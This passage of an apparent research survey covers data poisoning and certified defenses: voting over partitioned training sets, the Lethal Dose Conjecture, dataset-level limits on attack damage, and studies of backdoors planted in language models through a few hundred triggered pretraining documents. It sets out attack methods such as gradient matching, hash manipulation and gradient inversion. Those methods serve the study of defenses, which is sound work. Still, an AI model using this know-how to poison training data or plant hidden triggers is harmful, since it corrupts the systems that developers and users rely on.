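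Editing an existing image counts as two changes because the edit may change the image's hash and move it to a different part of the data, which alters both parts. The certificate of 45 therefore covers 45 uploaded images but only 22 edited ones.

The defender can compute the certificate without having the clean data. If the training set differs from the clean one by at most 45 examples, training on the clean one would have produced the same answer. This holds even if the photograph contains a trigger of any size, because the argument concerns only the training set. But that answer may be wrong, since a tennis ball pasted onto a photograph could still fool 250 cleanly trained networks.

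### The cost in accuracy

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the vote classifies correctly and certifies against a given number of changes. The attacker may choose these changes separately for each test image, as in the targeted attacks that Hanneke and colleagues study. In the table, the median certificate is the number of changes at which certified accuracy falls to 50%. GTSRB is a set of 39,209 photographs of German traffic signs.

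| Dataset | Parts | Images per part | Accuracy of one network | Accuracy of the vote | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |
| GTSRB | 50 | 784 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
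| GTSRB | 100 | 392 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

On MNIST, at least half of the test images tolerate 509 changes, or 0.85% of the training set. On CIFAR-10, the best figure is nine changes, or 0.018%, and the vote is right on only 70% of images, compared with about 93% for the undefended networks that Jin and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10.

With k parts, a certificate cannot exceed k/2, so using more parts raises this limit but leaves each network with fewer images. On CIFAR-10 the second effect is stronger, and going from 50 parts to 250 lowers the median certificate. With 1,000 parts the vote gets most images wrong, so there is no median certificate. Hanneke and colleagues' proof requires roughly that many parts for 150 poisoned images.

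To certify any CIFAR-10 prediction against 150 uploaded images, a defender would need at least 300 networks, each trained on about 167 images, and nearly all of them would have to agree.

### Getting more from the same data

Bagging, an older way to combine models, trains each one on a random sample of the data, so a single example may reach several models. In theory, this differs little from training on separate parts. Levine and Feizi consider an attacker who flips 200 of 60,000 training labels, and models that each use 50 labels. A random sample contains a flipped label with probability 15.4%, while with separate parts the flipped labels can reach at most 16.7% of the models.

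Bagging's guarantee concerns the average over all possible samples, which in practice a defender can only estimate from a limited number of models. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, compare published results on CIFAR-10. DPA certifies correct answers for more than 46% of test images against 10 poisoned images and about 34% against 20. Defenses based on random samples certify less than 40% and less than 25%, respectively, and their certificates have a 0.1% chance of being wrong. The comparison is slightly unfair to the sampling defenses because they cover a somewhat broader range of attackers.

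Wang and colleagues also improve on DPA with Finite Aggregation, which lets the training sets overlap. It splits the data into kd small parts and trains kd models on d parts each. As in DPA, each model trains on 1/k of the data, and each example affects 1/k of the models. The improvement comes from a less pessimistic count of the votes an attacker can change. DPA has to assume that every poisoned example takes a vote away from the winner. In Finite Aggregation, each example reaches a known group of d models, and some of them may already vote for the runner-up, so poisoning them gains the attacker nothing.

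In the dog example, suppose every such group votes in the same proportions as the whole, 60.4% for "dog" and 24% for "cat". One poisoned example can then reduce the lead by 68% as much as in DPA, and the certificate rises from 45 to 66. This is the largest possible gain for these votes, because if the groups differ, the attacker can target the groups that most favor "dog". In experiments, Finite Aggregation raised the share of certified test images by up to 3.05 percentage points on MNIST, 3.87 on CIFAR-10 and 4.77 on GTSRB, with no loss of clean accuracy. The method requires training d times as many models as DPA.

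Run-Off Election, which votes in two stages, raises the certificates of both DPA and Finite Aggregation, according to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang and Feizi, 2023).

### Certificates against small triggers

All these methods let the attacker put anything into a poisoned example. Defenders can certify more if they assume the attacker makes only small changes. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, set separate limits on how many training examples the attacker changes, how far each one moves, whether its label changes, and how large a trigger the test image may contain. Their attacker cannot add or remove examples.

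The defender draws a random sample of the training set, adds random noise to the sampled images and to the test image, trains a model and records its prediction. Rose and Oprea repeat this with 10,000 models for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10, and average the predictions. Sampling leaves out most of the poisoned examples, and the noise obscures the attacker's changes to the rest.

The certificate comes from a bound on how much the attack can change the distribution of these noisy datasets, using measures of difference called f-divergences. One of them is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the attack moves the distribution by at most 15% in total variation, no class's share of the vote can change by more than 15 percentage points.

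For example, suppose each model trains on a sample of 100 images, 1% of the training set is poisoned, and the standard deviation of the noise is twice the distance the attacker can move an image. About 37% of the samples contain no poison. Without noise, the attacker could in the worst case control the models trained on the other 63%, so no lead is safe. With noise, Rose and Oprea's formula limits the change in any class's share to about 15 points, so a lead of more than about 30 points is safe. If the attacker can also add a trigger of the same size to the test image, the limit rises to about 27 points, and the lead has to exceed 54.

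In a test on handwritten 1s and 7s, the method kept more than 45% certified accuracy against backdoors when 2% of the training images were poisoned. An older defense, RAB, which adds noise but trains every model on the full dataset, certified nothing useful when more than 0.5% of the images were poisoned.

The attacker in this test could move an image by a distance of at most 1, roughly the same as turning one pixel from black to white. In a test on MNIST without triggers, noise gave a clear advantage over plain bagging at that distance but almost none at 2. The certificate therefore doesn't protect against a visible sticker. Within its limits, however, it guarantees that the trigger itself doesn't change the answer, which DPA does not guarantee.

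### Predictions without a certificate

Wang and Feizi tested DPA on a larger problem, ImageNet reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, with 1.28 million training images and 1,000 classes. A single network classified 52.5% of the test images correctly. A vote among three networks got 35.9% right, and a vote among 16 got 18.3%. Accuracy fell much less when the right class only had to be among 100 guesses, from 97.0% for the single network to 83.2% for the 16 networks.

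Wang and Feizi made the networks narrower as their number grew, so training all 16 took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for the single network. But classifying the test images took six to eight times as long as with the single network.

With 16 networks, no certificate can cover more than eight changes. Wang and Feizi then planted backdoors using many more than eight poisoned images. They used a black square as the trigger and changed the images' labels to the attacker's class. The table gives the attack success rates.

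| Trigger | Poisoned images | One network | Four networks | Sixteen networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 pixels | 32 | 70.3% | 56.9% | 22.5% |
| 16 × 16 pixels | 128 | 95.0% | 92.2% | 83.5% |
| 16 × 16 pixels | 384 | 98.3% | 96.5% | 97.3% |
| One pixel | 1,281 | 67.4% | 4.5% | 0.4% |
| One pixel | 3,843 | 80.9% | 66.9% | 2.1% |

The vote among 16 networks stopped an attack with 1,281 poisoned images, about 160 times as many as it could certify. The certificate assumes that a single poisoned example is enough to control a network, but each of the 16 networks received about 80 poisoned images and still didn't learn the one-pixel trigger. Wang and Feizi call this "poisoning overfitting". If the training set shrinks while the poisoning rate stays the same, a network may memorize its few poisoned images without learning to respond to the trigger on new ones. Certificates that analyze the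 training process can avoid assuming that one poisoned example is enough.

A missing certificate therefore means only that the proof doesn't cover that prediction. Showing that an attacker can change the prediction requires an attack that does it. For the large trigger, the proof covers at most eight images and the attack almost always succeeds with 384, so the true limit is somewhere in between.

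The number of poisoned images an attacker needs is probably well below 384, because these attacks were not designed against voting. An attacker who knows the hash function might be able to adjust a few pixels to choose which part each image goes into. Nine of the 16 networks make a majority, so at 24 images each the attacker would need 216 images instead of 384. Wang and Feizi propose a hash that multiplies the pixel values by random weights before adding them up, which makes this harder, though the certificate holds in either case.

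Mistakes made without any attack also lower certified accuracy. With 1,000 parts on CIFAR-10, the vote misclassifies more than half of the test images when the training data is clean, so those images cannot be certified as correct.

### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

A different defense might certify far more than voting does. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, propose a limit on how much any defense can achieve:

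*If the most data-efficient learner needs n clean examples for an accurate prediction, then any defense can tolerate at most order N/n poisoned examples in a training set of size N.*

The formal version of the conjecture concerns a single test input and its most likely label. Let n be the smallest number of clean examples from which some learner predicts that label with probability at least a constant τ. The conjecture is that for every learner and every N, there is an attack that adds and removes, on average, at most a constant times N/n examples and makes the learner no more likely than a random guess to predict the label.

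This attacker is strong because they know the distribution of the clean data and can remove examples as well as add them. The conjecture also covers only what Wang and colleagues call plausible learners, whose answers depend on the training data in a sensible way. This condition excludes, for example, a learner that always answers "dog", which needs no data to classify a dog correctly and can't be affected by poison.

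If N/n of the N examples are poisoned, a random sample of n examples contains one poisoned example on average. So if a task needs 500 clean images, the limit for a training set of 50,000 is on the order of 100 poisoned images. DPA reaches this order by training each network on about n examples, which gives it about N/n votes. If the conjecture is true, no defense can beat DPA by more than a constant factor, as long as DPA uses the most data-efficient learner.

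Wang and colleagues analyze three kinds of task:

- **Naming clusters.** The learner can already sort inputs perfectly into k groups and only has to find out which label belongs to which group. This takes on the order of k clean examples. An attacker can defeat any plausible learner by swapping two labels throughout the data, which affects a share 2/k of it.
- **Memorizing.** There are m inputs with unrelated labels, so the learner has to see an input in order to know its label. This takes on the order of m examples, and poisoning a share of order 1/m is enough to defeat any learner on a chosen input.
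- **Separating Gaussian clouds.** Each of k classes is a Gaussian cloud with an unknown center, and the right label belongs to the nearest center. The attacker shifts the examples of a rival class until its center seems just as near.

A more general argument again uses two explanations for the same data. Suppose the correct label for a test input differs between two distributions whose total variation distance is δ. Wang and colleagues prove that a learner needs at least on the order of 1/δ clean examples to tell the distributions apart reliably, and that an attacker can make N examples from one look exactly like a sample from the other by changing δN of them on average. If δ is 1%, the learner needs at least on the order of 100 clean examples, and an attacker can make the two cases indistinguishable by poisoning 1% of the data on average.

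But the first of these results is only a minimum, and noisy labels can require many more clean examples. Suppose a coin lands heads 50.5% of the time and a learner has to say which side is more likely. The learner needs about 10,000 tosses to be right 84% of the time, so with 50,000 tosses N/n is 5. Heads typically leads by 500 in 50,000 tosses, so an attacker has to add or remove about 500 tosses, or 100 times N/n, to fool a learner that simply counts. If the coin lands heads 55% of the time, n is about 100, and the attacker has to add or remove about 5,000 tosses, or 10 times N/n.

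This ratio keeps growing as the coin gets closer to fair, so no single constant works for all coins. The conjecture, read literally, therefore seems to fail when labels are very noisy. The Gaussian proof doesn't rule this out, because it too gives only a minimum for n. The conjecture is more believable for tasks with almost no label noise, such as naming the animal in a clear photograph.

### A limit for each task and each test input

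Bounds based on the VC dimension, such as the one by Chornomaz and colleagues, concern the worst data distribution for a class of models. The conjecture instead fixes the data distribution and the test input first, and n is the number of examples needed for that input. A network with ten million parameters has the same VC dimension whether it is learning to recognize digits or dog breeds, but n can differ greatly between the two tasks.

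Inputs within one task can differ as well. Wang and colleagues note that on MNIST, 1s are usually easier to learn than 6s, 8s and 9s, so 1s would be expected to tolerate more poison. In the Gaussian case, suppose there are ten classes and 50,000 training examples. The formulas don't depend on the number of dimensions, and the figures here ignore constant factors. For a test input that is one unit closer to its own class's center than to any other, the minimum is about 26 clean examples and an attack takes about 1,900 changes. If the input is only 0.1 units closer, the minimum is about 250 clean examples and an attack takes about 200 changes.

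*What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) explains that one can bound overall error by averaging the tolerable number of poisoned examples over all test inputs, or get a worst-case guarantee by taking the lowest number.

The conjecture is hard to apply because nobody knows n for a real task. Testing a learner can show that a certain number of examples is enough, but not that every other learner would need as many. Each test therefore gives a lower bound on the tolerable amount of poison, but proving that a defense had to fail requires an upper bound.

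The available evidence suggests that the conjecture does not explain why the filters that Qi and colleagues broke failed. Their attacks used 150 mislabeled images among 50,000, which exceeds N/n only if n is more than 333. In a variant of DPA, Levine and Feizi trained classifiers on 50 labels each, using image features learned without labels from all of CIFAR-10. Each classifier was right on 75.8% of test images. So if the defender has trustworthy features, n may be 50 or less for most images, and the limit would be on the order of 1,000 poisoned images. This comparison is rough because the constant is unknown.

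### More data-efficient models

Whether or not the conjecture is true, DPA turns any gain in data efficiency into larger certificates. Wang and colleagues showed this by changing only how they trained the networks, mainly by using AutoAugment, a published set of random image distortions that makes the training data more varied. The new networks matched the accuracy of the old ones with half as many images on CIFAR-10 and a quarter to a third as many on GTSRB.

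They could therefore divide the data into more parts without making each network less accurate. At similar certified accuracy, DPA tolerated roughly twice as many poisoned examples on CIFAR-10 and more than three times as many on GTSRB.

These gains show that a defense can do better, but they don't test the conjecture because they don't show that every defense has a limit. A comparison with nearest-neighbor methods, which classify an image by the labels of similar training images, is slightly more relevant. An earlier paper had found that these methods could certify much more than DPA when the defender accepted low accuracy. If DPA is nearly optimal, that advantage must come from a more data-efficient learner. Wang and colleagues built a learner from the same measure of similarity, used it inside DPA and got certificates similar to those of the nearest-neighbor methods.

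### Rare but useful examples

Voting makes predictions insensitive to any small group of training examples, but some correct predictions depend on a small group. The learning theorist Vitaly Feldman argued that natural data have a long tail, meaning many kinds of input that are each rare but together make up a substantial share of the data. A rare kind may have only one or two training examples, and nothing else in the data reveals their label. According to this argument, a learner has to memorize some of these examples to reach the highest accuracy, because it cannot classify similar test inputs correctly if it ignores them as possible noise.

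Suppose three of 50,000 training images show a hairless breed of dog that networks tend to mistake for a cat. In a vote among 250 networks, at most three were trained on an image of the breed. If most of the others classify a new dog of that breed as a cat, the vote is wrong. A single network trained on all the data could memorize the three images and classify the new dog correctly.

An attacker who can remove examples can defeat any defense that relies on these three images by removing them. This matches the conjecture, since N/n is about three when a learner needs about 17,000 clean examples to expect to see one such image. But the vote makes this mistake even without an attack, while a single network makes it only when attacked, so voting lowers accuracy on rare inputs without protecting them.

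The published results don't show how much of the lost accuracy comes from the long tail. With 50 parts, each CIFAR-10 network trains on only 1,000 images and gets 44% of the test images wrong, which is far too many for rare images alone to explain. Measuring the effect would require comparing the accuracy lost on common and rare kinds of images.

Defenders can reply that a more data-efficient learner needs fewer examples of every kind, including rare ones. The benefit can be large, as in Levine and Feizi's variant of DPA for attackers who can flip labels but cannot change the images. Its classifiers share features learned from all the images, and only the labels are split into parts. With 1,000 parts on CIFAR-10, the vote was right on 89.0% of test images, compared with 44.5% for ordinary DPA, and the median certificate was 392 flipped labels.

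For handwritten 1s and 7s, the pair Steinhardt and colleagues studied, each classifier needed only one label, because the digits form two clusters and the vote only has to determine which label belongs to which cluster. The vote classified 95.5% of test images correctly, and every correct answer was certified against 5,952 flips among the 13,007 training labels.

These certificates hold only if the attacker cannot change the images. If strangers can upload images and the features are learned from them, a single poisoned image could affect every classifier and might change every vote. A defender could instead use features from a network pretrained on other data, but would then have to trust that data and whoever trained the network.

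Pretraining also helps with only part of the long tail. A network that has learned about fur, ears and posture from other photographs may recognize a hairless dog after seeing one example. But no learner can infer an arbitrary label, such as the name of a particular dog, without having seen it. If only a few unverified examples contain such a label, the defender must either trust them or do without the answer.

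## Why some datasets resist poisoning better than the worst case

The same amount of poison can greatly raise a classifier's error on one dataset and hardly affect it on another. If an attacker adds poison equal to 3% of the training set, the best known attacks raise a linear classifier's error by about 2 percentage points for telling handwritten 1s from 7s and about 32 points for telling spam from ordinary email, although Kearns and Li's formula gives 3% in both cases.

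### A limit on every attack against one dataset

Steinhardt and colleagues compute how much damage any attack can do to a given dataset when the defender uses a given filter. Their filter removes examples that lie too far from the average of their class, either in total distance or along the line between the two class averages. The defender then trains a linear classifier by minimizing the hinge loss, which is zero for an example classified correctly by a wide enough margin and grows steadily as the score moves toward the wrong side. Every misclassified example has a loss of at least 1, so an average loss of 0.08 on clean data means at most 8% error.

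The calculation can start from any classifier, even one the defender never uses. Let L be its average loss on the clean data and ℓ its largest loss on any example that could pass the filter. If the attacker adds a share ε of poisoned examples, this classifier's total loss is at most L + εℓ. Training picks the classifier with the lowest total loss, so the defender's total loss, and therefore its loss on the clean data alone, is also at most L + εℓ. With L = 0.02, ℓ = 0.2 and ε = 0.3, the limit is 0.08. If an example with a loss of 10 could pass the filter, the limit would be 3.02, which is too high to constrain the error.

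An algorithm searches for a classifier that gives a low limit on how much an attack can damage the training loss. It repeatedly finds the worst example that passes the filter and adjusts the classifier to fit it. These examples also make up an attack, and with enough of them its damage nearly reaches the limit. The limit applies only approximately to test error, because this step assumes that training loss and test error are close and that the filter doesn't remove clean examples that matter.

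The Dogfish image dataset has 1,800 training photographs of dogs and fish, each represented by 2,048 numbers from a pretrained network. With 30% poison, the calculated upper limit on test error was 10%, and no attack tested got above 4%. For emails and film reviews, the limits were far above the damage the attacks did, partly because the calculation allows fractional word counts. But the attacks alone show that text is easier to poison than images, and the film reviews contain 89,527 different words in which an attacker can hide poison.

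Like the limit for 1s and 7s, these assume that the filter knows the true class averages. If it has to estimate them, an attacker can put most of the poison at one point, which pulls an average toward that point and rotates the line along which the filter measures distance. The filter then accepts examples far outside the original cutoff. With 30% poison, this raised the error on Dogfish from 1% to 22%. With 5% or less, Steinhardt and colleagues could still show that both image datasets were safe.

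A defender could use the method to compare filters on a clean dataset, but it can't certify a model trained on suspect data. It also doesn't cover deep networks, where an attacker might steer training into a bad solution even though a better one exists.

### Separation, spread and room for poison

Suya and colleagues, in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, look for properties that predict the damage. A linear classifier with weights w gives an input x the score w·x, plus a constant. They measure three quantities along this score:

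- **Separation (Sep)** is the distance between the average scores of the two classes.
- **Spread (SD)** is the standard deviation of the scores within a class.
- **Room for poison (Size)** is the highest score minus the lowest among all the examples that the attacker may add.

They extend the argument of Steinhardt and colleagues to prove that, after the best possible attack,

*error ≤ L + ε · ℓ(Size),*

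where L is now the clean loss of the classifier trained on clean data, and ℓ(Size) is the loss of an example that lies a distance Size on the wrong side. For the hinge loss, this is 1 + Size. Well-separated classes with little spread make the first term small, and strict limits on what the attacker can add make the second term small.

They also find the exact best attack when each input is a single number and the classifier chooses only a cutoff and which side of it counts as positive. Suppose the two classes have averages of −1 and 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the clean error is 2.3%. The attacker adds 3% poison with the wrong labels, at the most extreme values allowed. By their formula, the error stays at 2.3% as long as those values lie within about 59 units of zero. Beyond that, the classifier gets a lower total loss by swapping the two labels, and the error jumps to 97.7%. If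 the class averages were half as far apart, 31 units would be enough to cause the swap.

The table gives their results for linear classifiers trained with the hinge loss and no filter, after the strongest of several attacks with 3% poison. Adult contains census records. The filtered emails leave out the 3% closest to the boundary between the classes.

| Dataset | Error before attack | Added error (points) | Sep/SD | Sep/Size |
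|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 1 and 7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| Digits 6 and 9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Emails | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Filtered emails | 0.2% | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

Datasets with higher ratios generally suffered less damage. Error before the attack predicted the damage poorly, since the filtered emails had the lowest error and suffered the most damage. Dogfish lost more accuracy here with 3% poison than in the earlier experiments with 30% poison and an ideal filter, so its resistance depended heavily on that filter.

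The ratios are more useful than the theorem's limit. If the weights are scaled so that the class averages score 1 and −1, the second term for 1s and 7s is 0.03 × (1 + 2/0.23), or about 0.29, but the best attack added only 0.024. For the emails, the term is about 6, which is too large to be a meaningful limit.

Filtering the emails raised Sep/Size from 0.01 to 0.11, close to the value for 4s and 9s. An attack still raised the error from 3.2% to 28.8%, probably because the filter hardly changed Sep/SD. Better features can improve both ratios. When the researchers classified trucks and ships with features from increasingly well-trained networks, the damage fell as the ratios rose, with a correlation of −0.98. But the networks had trained on clean data, so the defender needs a source of features that the attacker can't poison.

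Suya and colleagues note that they have shown correlation, not causation. Seven datasets are also a small sample, and the ratios can't predict how many points of accuracy a model will lose to an attack.

### When clean data outpace the poison

Some systems learn continuously from a stream of examples, so new clean data can repair the damage from poisoning. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2019) compares two simple streams in which the attacker can insert one poisoned example for every ten clean ones. The learner updates a linear classifier after each example and rejects any input vector longer than 1.

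In the first stream, every input is 1 or −1 and the label is its sign. A single clean example contains everything there is to learn, and the attacker can't cause mistakes on more than 10% of the clean examples. In the second, each input has 10,000 coordinates, of which one is 1 or −1 and the rest are 0, and the label is the sign of the nonzero coordinate. The attacker can cause mistakes on at least half of the first million clean examples with probability above 99%, because each clean example corrects only one of the 10,000 weights, while a poisoned example can push all of them slightly in the wrong direction.

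Experiments with 10% poison gave a similar pattern, with the lowest errors on a breast cancer dataset with nine measurements per patient and the highest on film reviews with 100 features. On the reviews, attacks on weakly defended learners caused more mistakes than there were poisoned examples. Errors on images of digits and clothing fell in between, even though each image has 784 pixels. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the images' regular structure. The number of features therefore only roughly predicts how vulnerable a dataset is to poisoning.

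They also asked whether an attacker who can insert examples anywhere can move the classifier to chosen weights. If the defender limits only the length of the input vectors, the attacker always can, and halving the remaining distance to those weights takes a fixed number of extra examples. Limiting the distance along the line between the class averages could block every attack aimed at those weights while keeping 70–80% of the clean examples. However, the defender computed the averages from clean data, and all the classifiers were linear.

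### Which images a targeted attack can change

Test images within one dataset also differ in how easily an attacker can change the label the network gives them. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, mainly with gradient matching, an attack from Geiping's *Witches' Brew* (2020). The attacker leaves the training labels alone but makes barely visible changes to training images, chosen so that training on them moves the network's weights in the direction that would give the target image the attacker's label.

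Xu and colleagues tested attacks in which the attacker could alter 1% of CIFAR-10, or 500 images, and knew the data, the architecture and the training procedure. They tried to get 100 test images of planes misclassified as each of the nine other classes in turn, and trained eight networks for each attack. The average success rate was 78.9%, but 59% of the attacks succeeded on all eight networks, while 17% succeeded on less than 40% of them.

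To predict which images are hard to attack, researchers trained 100 networks on clean data and recorded how often each test image was labeled correctly across all passes through the data. Attacks succeeded 47% of the time on the 50 planes labeled correctly most often, and 94% of the time on the 50 labeled correctly least often. For individual cars, the success rate was 22% on one that the clean networks almost always recognized and 99% on one that they almost never recognized.

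This resembles the concentration result, in which an attacker turns an occasional error of clean training into a common one. The match isn't exact, because the theorem concerns variation between clean datasets, while Xu and colleagues varied the starting weights and the length of training. Some of the easy attacks also needed no poison, since the clean network already gave the attacker's label in 1,135 of 9,000 combinations of image and label across all ten classes.

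The gap between easy and hard images can be larger when the attacker has less poison. For dogs, an attack with 500 altered images succeeded more than 96% of the time in both groups. With 50, it succeeded 26% of the time on the hard images and 66% on the easy ones.

However, the score separates the extremes much better than it ranks ordinary images. Among 200 randomly chosen plane images, its correlation with attack success was only −0.14 for gradient matching but −0.51 for another attack. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes with 500 training images per class, the images with the lowest scores were sometimes the hardest to attack. The researchers suspect that the networks had not learned those classes well enough for the scores to be informative.

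A defender could use the scores to decide which predictions to check by hand, but a high score does not guarantee that an attack will fail. Even among the planes that clean networks recognized most reliably, the attack worked nearly half the time. Computing the scores also requires clean training data, which the defender considered here does not have.

### Lowering a deep network's overall accuracy

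Attacks on overall accuracy have been less successful against deep networks. In *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023) cite their own earlier attack, which added 3% poison and lowered accuracy by 1.1 points for a small network on handwritten digits and by 5.5 points for ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10. When they changed the digit network's weights directly, by less than the poisoning had, accuracy fell by 25 points. Harmful weights therefore exist close to the original ones, but the attacker has to find poison that makes training reach them.

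They derive a minimum amount of poison for reaching a chosen set of weights. Training can settle at those weights only if the gradients of the training examples cancel out there, so the poison has to offset the pull of the clean data. For logistic regression, where a linear classifier outputs probabilities, a poisoned example can offset at most 0.278 units of pull in the relevant direction. If the clean data pull the weights back toward zero with strength g, the attacker needs

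*ε ≥ g/0.278,*

where ε is the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of clean ones.

Suppose the attacker wants a classifier that gets 10% of the clean examples wrong and gives every clean example a score of 5 in favor of the predicted class. Then g is about 0.47, and the attacker needs at least 1.7 poisoned examples for every clean one. But dividing all the weights by five leaves every prediction the same and makes g negative, so this minimum drops to zero if the attacker can use arbitrarily extreme inputs.

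The formula therefore limits which weights an attacker can reach, but it doesn't directly limit the error. To rule out a given loss of accuracy, a defender would have to check every set of weights that causes it. Lu and colleagues also strengthened existing attacks by choosing target weights carefully, so earlier attacks were weak partly because they failed to find the right poison.

Bouaziz, Usunier and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, show that much worse damage is possible. Their attacker sees the network's current weights at every training step and adds new poisoned images to each batch. The attacker works out a harmful gradient, then searches for images and labels that produce nearly the same gradient. The images must have valid pixel values but don't have to be recognizable.

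When poison made up 1% of each batch, three of four training runs of a small network on CIFAR-10 diverged, and accuracy fell to 10%, the same as random guessing among ten classes. Without poison, networks of this design reached roughly 65%.

No lower bound at a 1% poisoning rate accounts for such a loss, and the result depended on how the defender trained. The runs that diverged used plain gradient descent. With Adam, a common alternative that rescales each update, 1% poison lowered the best accuracy by less than a percentage point. With 20% poison, the best accuracy was still above 61%, although training took much longer to reach it. Stopping training early also limited the damage.

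The 1% figure also understates the attacker's contribution. Because the poison is new at every step, an attacker who continues for all 50 passes through the data supplies about half as many different images as there are clean ones. Bouaziz and colleagues call their setting impractical for now. It could matter for a system that keeps learning from users' uploads and reveals its weights, but an attacker can't add new poison during training if the dataset is collected once beforehand.

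### What the attacker has to know

In most of these experiments, the attacker has the clean training data or a good substitute for it. This assumption is separate from the poisoning rate, and relaxing it can make the attacker provably weaker. *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks* (Deng, Garg and colleagues, 2021) proves this for the lasso, a form of linear regression that selects a small number of features. It compares an attacker who sees the training data with one who knows only the distribution the data came from. On some problems, the attacker who sees the data can make the lasso select a wrong feature, while even the best attack by the other usually fails.

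A simplified example shows how seeing the training data helps an attacker. Suppose there are 10,000 training examples and 10,000 irrelevant features, each of which agrees or disagrees with the label at random. The learner selects a feature if its numbers of agreements and disagreements differ by at least 500. By chance, the largest difference will be about 390. If each poisoned example can increase the difference by one for only one feature, an attacker who sees the data can target the feature with the largest difference and needs about 110 poisoned examples, while one who doesn't see the data has to choose a feature blindly and typically needs about 500.

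The proof doesn't show that secrecy protects every learner. Manoj and Blum showed that an attacker can sometimes plant a backdoor in a linear classifier without seeing the training data, and data scraped from public web pages are hard to keep secret. Still, an experiment in which the attacker knows the whole training set may overstate what an attacker who hasn't seen it could do with the same number of uploads.

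### Certificates from the training process

A defender who has a certificate for a particular dataset doesn't need to guess which attacks exist. Calculating how far the poison could move the model sometimes gives a stronger guarantee than voting.

The robustly-reliable learners of Balcan and colleagues certify a prediction when all low-error models agree on it. They are fast for linear classifiers if the inputs follow a well-behaved distribution such as a Gaussian. For other classes of models, they need a procedure that finds the model with the fewest mistakes, and nobody has one for deep networks.

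*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) describes abstract gradient training, which follows the training procedure step by step. In its simplest form, the defender keeps a lower and an upper limit for every weight and widens them at each step to cover any change the attacker could have caused. If every combination of weights within the final limits gives a test image the same label, the prediction is certified.

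Suppose each batch has 1,000 images, at most one of them is poisoned, and the defender clips every image's gradient to between −1 and 1 for each weight. Replacing one image then changes the average gradient by at most 0.002. With a step size of 0.1, this changes each update to a weight by at most 0.0002. Over 10,000 steps these changes can add up to 2, which is large for a network weight. The true limits are wider, because a change in the weights also changes the gradients of the clean images. The method therefore works best with large batches and short training. Its published tests covered electricity use, medical images and steering a car, with networks much smaller than ResNet-18.

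The limits on the weights may include combinations that no attack could produce, so this method can fail to certify a prediction that is safe. Mixed-integer programming, which researchers applied to this problem in 2026, can exclude those combinations by describing the attacker's choices, every training step and the final prediction as one optimization problem. If the solver finishes, it returns either the worst possible attack or a proof that none succeeds. But the optimization problem grows with every additional example, training step and unit in the network, and the time to solve it can grow exponentially. So far, the approach is practical only for very small models.

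Another approach assumes that the network is extremely wide, which removes the need to follow the training steps. Such a network behaves almost like a kernel method, with a measure of similarity between inputs that stays fixed during training. In *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2024) use this to work out how much the attacker can change the similarities, then use a solver to check whether any permitted change reverses a prediction.

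This calculation gets slower with more labeled training examples, but not with a wider network, and the experiments are mainly on graph data with few labels. The certificate is for the idealized wide network. A real network such as ResNet-18 learns its own features during training, which changes its measure of similarity, so the proof no longer applies.

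## Poisoned data in language-model training

Certified defenses have so far covered only small networks and datasets of at most about a million examples. Developers train language models on far more data, in two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in billions of tokens of text, much of it from the public web. In post-training, developers fine-tune the model on a smaller set of conversations and tasks so that it follows instructions. For a large model, 0.1% of the pretraining text can be more than 100,000 documents, so the difficulty of an attack depends heavily on whether the attacker must poison a fixed share of the data or a fixed number of documents.

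### A backdoor from 250 documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments by a team that included researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for efficient training. The largest model therefore saw 260 billion tokens. The team also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data and repeated each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

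Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then several hundred random tokens. The backdoor worked if the model wrote normally without the trigger and produced gibberish after it. The measure of success was how much the trigger raised perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. An increase of 50 meant noticeably garbled text. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest model.

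The same pattern appeared with a different behavior, in which the trigger made Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, switch from English to German. Across poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%, success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on.

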